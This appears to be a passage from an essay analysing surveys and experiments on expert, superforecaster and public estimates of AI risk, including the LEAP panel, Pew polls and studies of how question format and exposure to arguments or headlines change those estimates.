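In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. The figures below come from two rounds in spring 2026, which the institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

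| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI will manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |

The public was the least hopeful of the three groups, yet it also gave the lowest probability of serious harm. This makes sense if people expect AI to improve slowly, because weak AI can't do much good or much damage. The result also contradicts the idea that the public is panicking while experts are calm. Members of the public may feel more uneasy about AI than experts do, even though they think a large accident is less likely.

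In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did, but on this panel they expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts do. Some of this reversal may be because the panel has different experts from the tournament. However, superforecasters who took part in both the first round and the spring 2026 round also raised their estimates of AI's impact by more than the experts did.

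The panel's figures also cast some doubt on the size of Pew's gap. Experts in the two studies gave nearly the same answer about the effect on the country, 56% for Pew and 57.5% for LEAP. The public's answers were 17% for Pew and 42% for LEAP, so the gap is 39 points in Pew's study and under 16 in LEAP's. LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged people from earlier research, reweighted to resemble the country, and they may think about AI differently from the people Pew picked by address. The surveys are also nearly two years apart, but a change of mood probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pew's own polls show no sign that Americans have warmed to AI since 2024.

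LEAP also asked about an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts had to imagine two versions of 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
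| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts who thought about the reasons mostly agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting, which is relevant to Pinker's faith in learning from failure. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave 10%, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about speed. This may be because LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields.

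In 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but that figure turned out not to be a probability. It therefore can't be used to combine the two rows into one overall risk. Doing so, and counting everything else as slow progress, would give 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2, or about 3.8%, by 2100.

The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world best matched the rapid scenario. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of spectacular progress, and expects everyone to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to if it doesn't. Another is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both might answer 23%, though the second sees no chance of spectacular progress. After critics on an online forum pointed this out, the institute rewrote its report to say that experts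 expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs by 2030, and panellists had no option for less progress than that. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. In that scenario, AI would also rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, which by November 2026 underestimated AI, at least in mathematics.

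The panel had been cautious about mathematics too. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, fourteen years before that deadline. The panel made its catastrophe forecasts in May and June, so they don't reflect the proof.

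### The Metaculus date

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them, gives earlier dates for powerful AI than LEAP's expert panel does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that Metaculus's median date for transformative AI was 2032 as of April 2026. The paper defines transformative AI as machines that can, unaided, do every economically valuable task better than people. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that to happen in 2050 if it happens at all. LEAP's definition covers only mental work, which should make its date earlier, so the real disagreement may be wider than the 18 years between the two dates.

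The 2032 figure is a forecast of when a capability will arrive, which by itself implies nothing about extinction. Sites like Metaculus have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Those questions ran for a few years at most. Extinction questions have a further problem, because forecasters can only ever earn points on them for correctly predicting survival.

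### Why experts and the public differ

Distrust of AI companies can hardly account for the 39-point difference in optimism between experts and the public, because experts are almost as distrustful. In Pew's surveys, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac asked Americans about the companies' leaders, and 74% had little or no trust in them.

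The experts' answers suggest that distrust of the companies isn't the main cause of pessimism about AI. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The two groups differed much less in their outlook. The Pew Research Center's tables show that 55% of the university experts expected AI to be good for the country, against 63% of those at private firms. Distrust may make people a little more pessimistic, but it doesn't make experts as pessimistic as the public.

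Americans have so far become more concerned about AI as they have become more familiar with it, which counts against another theory, that people fear AI because they don't know it. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 40%, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 51%. Among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026.

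Technical knowledge might still affect people's views of AI, even though ordinary use doesn't. Experts think more highly of what AI can do. In Pew's survey, 51% of experts said today's AI would drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public. But people who admire a technology are more likely to make a career in it. Surveys taken at a single time can't show whether experts hold these views because of what they have learned or because of what attracted them to the field.

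The word "Robopocalypse" implies that fiction explains public fear of AI. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of the British public's reactions to eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. The best-known stories were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only the two stories in which AI makes life easier or longer produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

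The results fit the theory that films have shaped what people imagine, but they don't show that films caused the worry. Someone who already fears AI may pay more attention to stories about it, and the other two hopeful stories worried people too. Cave and his colleagues also had no expert group to compare with the public. AI researchers have seen the *Terminator* films as well, so fiction could explain the gap between expert and public views only if it affects researchers less.

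The groups also worry about different harms. Pew found that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, while 57% of the public and 37% of experts were that concerned about people losing touch with one another. The two groups were closer on false information, at 66% of the public and 70% of experts. When LEAP's forecasters explained how AI might cause a major disaster, they most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, which have little to do with killer robots in films or with job losses.

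Some of the difference between expert and public views may come from how people expect AI to affect them personally, rather than from disagreement about what it will do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. These experts thought that AI developers and governments had most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks, while users and the public were the most vulnerable to them, according to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study. In Pew's surveys, about three-quarters of both experts and the public expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers. A cashier who expects AI to harm her and a researcher who expects to benefit from it could therefore agree about what AI will do. This can't explain different estimates of extinction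 risk, though, because extinction would kill experts and the public alike.

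## Experiments on how wording and exposure change risk estimates

Polls of AI risk often differ in wording, sample and date at once, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as the answer format, the arguments people hear or the headlines they read. The experiments on AI risk don't all do this, but they explain some of the differences between polls.

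### Five per cent or one in 15 million

For its 2023 report on the extinction tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median answer of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's experts had given 6% and 3%.

In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to estimate the risk of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%.

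Perhaps most people have no settled number for something so remote and write whatever seems to mean "possible, but very unlikely" in the format they are given. Everyday percentages, such as the chance of rain, mostly lie between 1 and 99, while people use "one in a million" for lotteries. Or perhaps the examples influenced the answers, because someone who has just read the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president will look for a similar number. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result can't separate these explanations. That would take four groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X", with only one group in each pair seeing the examples.

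Research on risk communication suggests that format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20". Someone expressing the same slight worry both ways would therefore write a smaller chance in the "1 in X" format, though surely not 600,000 times smaller. The review recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but advises against making people compare "1 in X" figures with different denominators, as the list of examples did.

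Two Rethink Priorities polls with different answer formats produced results that are hard to reconcile. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) describes a June 2023 poll of 2,407 American adults. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In April, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal options, 66% chose "not at all likely". At least half of the June respondents gave a chance of 15% or more, so if opinion hadn't changed, at least 16% of Americans would have had to give both answers. The April poll asked about the next ten and fifty years, so the longer period in the June poll may explain part of the difference.

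A survey's answer format can also affect risk estimates. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young had members of the American public enter their estimates in a text box, on a slider or with buttons showing ranges. People who were given the buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Young thinks this is because two of the buttons were "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem more acceptable.

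Answers to yes-or-no questions can vary less with wording. In April 2023 YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no context, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides.

The "1 in X" result weakens Grace's argument that AI researchers who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%, because the graduates' medians were 2% and 5% before they switched to one in many millions. Grace makes a stronger argument in AI Impacts' FAQ. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were also garbled versions of tiny numbers. If they were sincere, it would be odd for hardly anyone to sincerely believe in something near 5%. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one team has found the effect, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable.

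No published study seems to have asked AI researchers the "1 in X" question, though they should be more comfortable with small probabilities than the public. Until one does, there is very little reason to trust the public's percentages as probabilities. Comparisons between risks may be more reliable. The graduates' median for AI was two-fifths of their median for all causes in percentages and half of it in "1 in X". AI's share of the estimated risk therefore changed little, even though the estimates themselves were hundreds of thousands of times lower in the "1 in X" format.

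### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk on the book at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

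The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Respondents chose from seven bands, and of the 89, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but because the bands are wide, this could reflect a change of much less than 20 points.

The starting figure is the more surprising of the two, at about three times the mean of 16.2% that Grace and colleagues got from AI researchers with nearly the same question. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they don't represent the public or Harvard. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who put the danger at 50% on that assumption, but saw an 80% chance that governments would step in and remove it, would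 answer 50% here and 10% to the researchers' question.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. All these groups started with similar estimates.

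Some people may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker hoped for, and the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own speech. The result is still believable, because a six-point rise after an hour is modest and people who have heard an argument before have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. Months of argument likewise changed neither side's views in Karger and colleagues' tournament.

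A sceptical speaker might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. Grace and Young's poll, which asked people for an estimate before and after reading one argument that AI is dangerous, gives some reason to think so. In the first round, they printed counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round of 500 people, they left out the counterarguments, and 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy", but it suggests that many people without settled views go along with whatever they read last.

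### Telling people what experts think

Campaigners often cite expert opinion as a reason to worry. It was one of eleven arguments in Grace and Young's poll, and it did worse at raising people's risk estimates than the other ten, including a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested why. According to the text, experts give extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)", but the median participant's initial estimate was 11%. Anyone who starts above 5% has a reason to lower their estimate when they learn that experts say 5%. The same survey result could alarm someone who had never thought about the risk but reassure someone whose estimate was already high, for example because they had just seen *The Terminator*.

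The ranking of the arguments is not very reliable. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 saw each argument, and at the overall rates about nine of them would have raised their risk estimates and seven would have lowered them. Two or three different responses could reorder the list. People also rated the dummy argument, a remark about music, third most compelling, which suggests that many answers were close to random. A better test would tell a large random group the researchers' median estimate, tell another group nothing, and compare people who had started from the same estimate.

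### Doom headlines and present harms

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

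| Experiment | Participants | Effect of doom headlines on belief that AI can cause catastrophe | Effect on ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 (1–5 scale) | AI's capability to cause them: +0.18 (1–5 scale) |
| May 2024 | 3,000 in the US and UK | Not measured this way | Impact: −0.42; likelihood: +0.36 (1–10 scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 (1–5 scale) | Impact: +0.11; likelihood: +0.07 (1–10 scales) |

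Reading the doom headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, when these readers thought present harms would matter less if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore applied a stricter standard, which the fall in May narrowly missed. The larger June experiment found no such fall. The rise of 0.36 in likelihood was not reliable either.

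In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about bias or fake news. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage, because participants answered after a single reading. They also can't settle whether existential risk distracts governments from present harms, because a parliamentary committee has to divide its time between the two, whereas a reader can rate both 9 out of 10.

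Longer reading doesn't affect all views about AI equally. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for a real change was very strong (a likelihood ratio of about 147,000). They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which could account for some of that shift. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to extinction.

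Raising someone's estimate may not make them act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. This fits The Argument's poll, in which few of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority.

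### Killer robots, human-like language and Y2K

The experiments that come closest to testing the Robopocalypse comparison concern weapons. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse them of scaremongering. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the label's effect in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she describes on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons", and the two groups gave almost the same answers. Carpenter also found no sign that the "killer robots" label made the subject look silly.

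In Good Authority, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young report a related test on 1,000 Americans. They asked half the sample about the weapons first, and the other half first about which science-fiction films and series they had seen. The order made no difference overall. People who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The films may not be the cause, since people who choose to watch many of them may already have different views.

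*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a national survey experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found that text affected support for AI more than images did. People who read about AI as social progress were more supportive than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Images of menacing film AIs did not by themselves change support for developing, funding or banning AI, although images did affect opinion when combined with certain texts.

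Pinker's theory that people project human motives onto machines can also be tested by varying how AI is described. Besides the Doomsday packet, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and others described the same systems as mechanisms. On twelve of thirteen measures, including fear of losing control, the evidence favoured no difference between the two. This counts against the idea that careless wording creates the fear, at least within one sitting. But everyone in the study had already spent years hearing people talk about AI as if it were a person, and half an hour of reading mechanistic descriptions may not undo that.

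No published experiment seems to have tested how the Y2K comparison, or a list of past panics, affects people's estimates of AI risk. The killer-robot studies are not a substitute, because they concern weapons and a label that campaigners chose to win support, whereas critics say "Robopocalypse" to make a fear look foolish. Pollsters could test the Y2K comparison cheaply by telling one random group that the bug was a false alarm, another that programmers repaired a real fault in time, and a third nothing, then asking everyone for the chance that AI causes extinction. A fourth group could read only that AI is "the new Y2K", which would show which of the two stories people assume.
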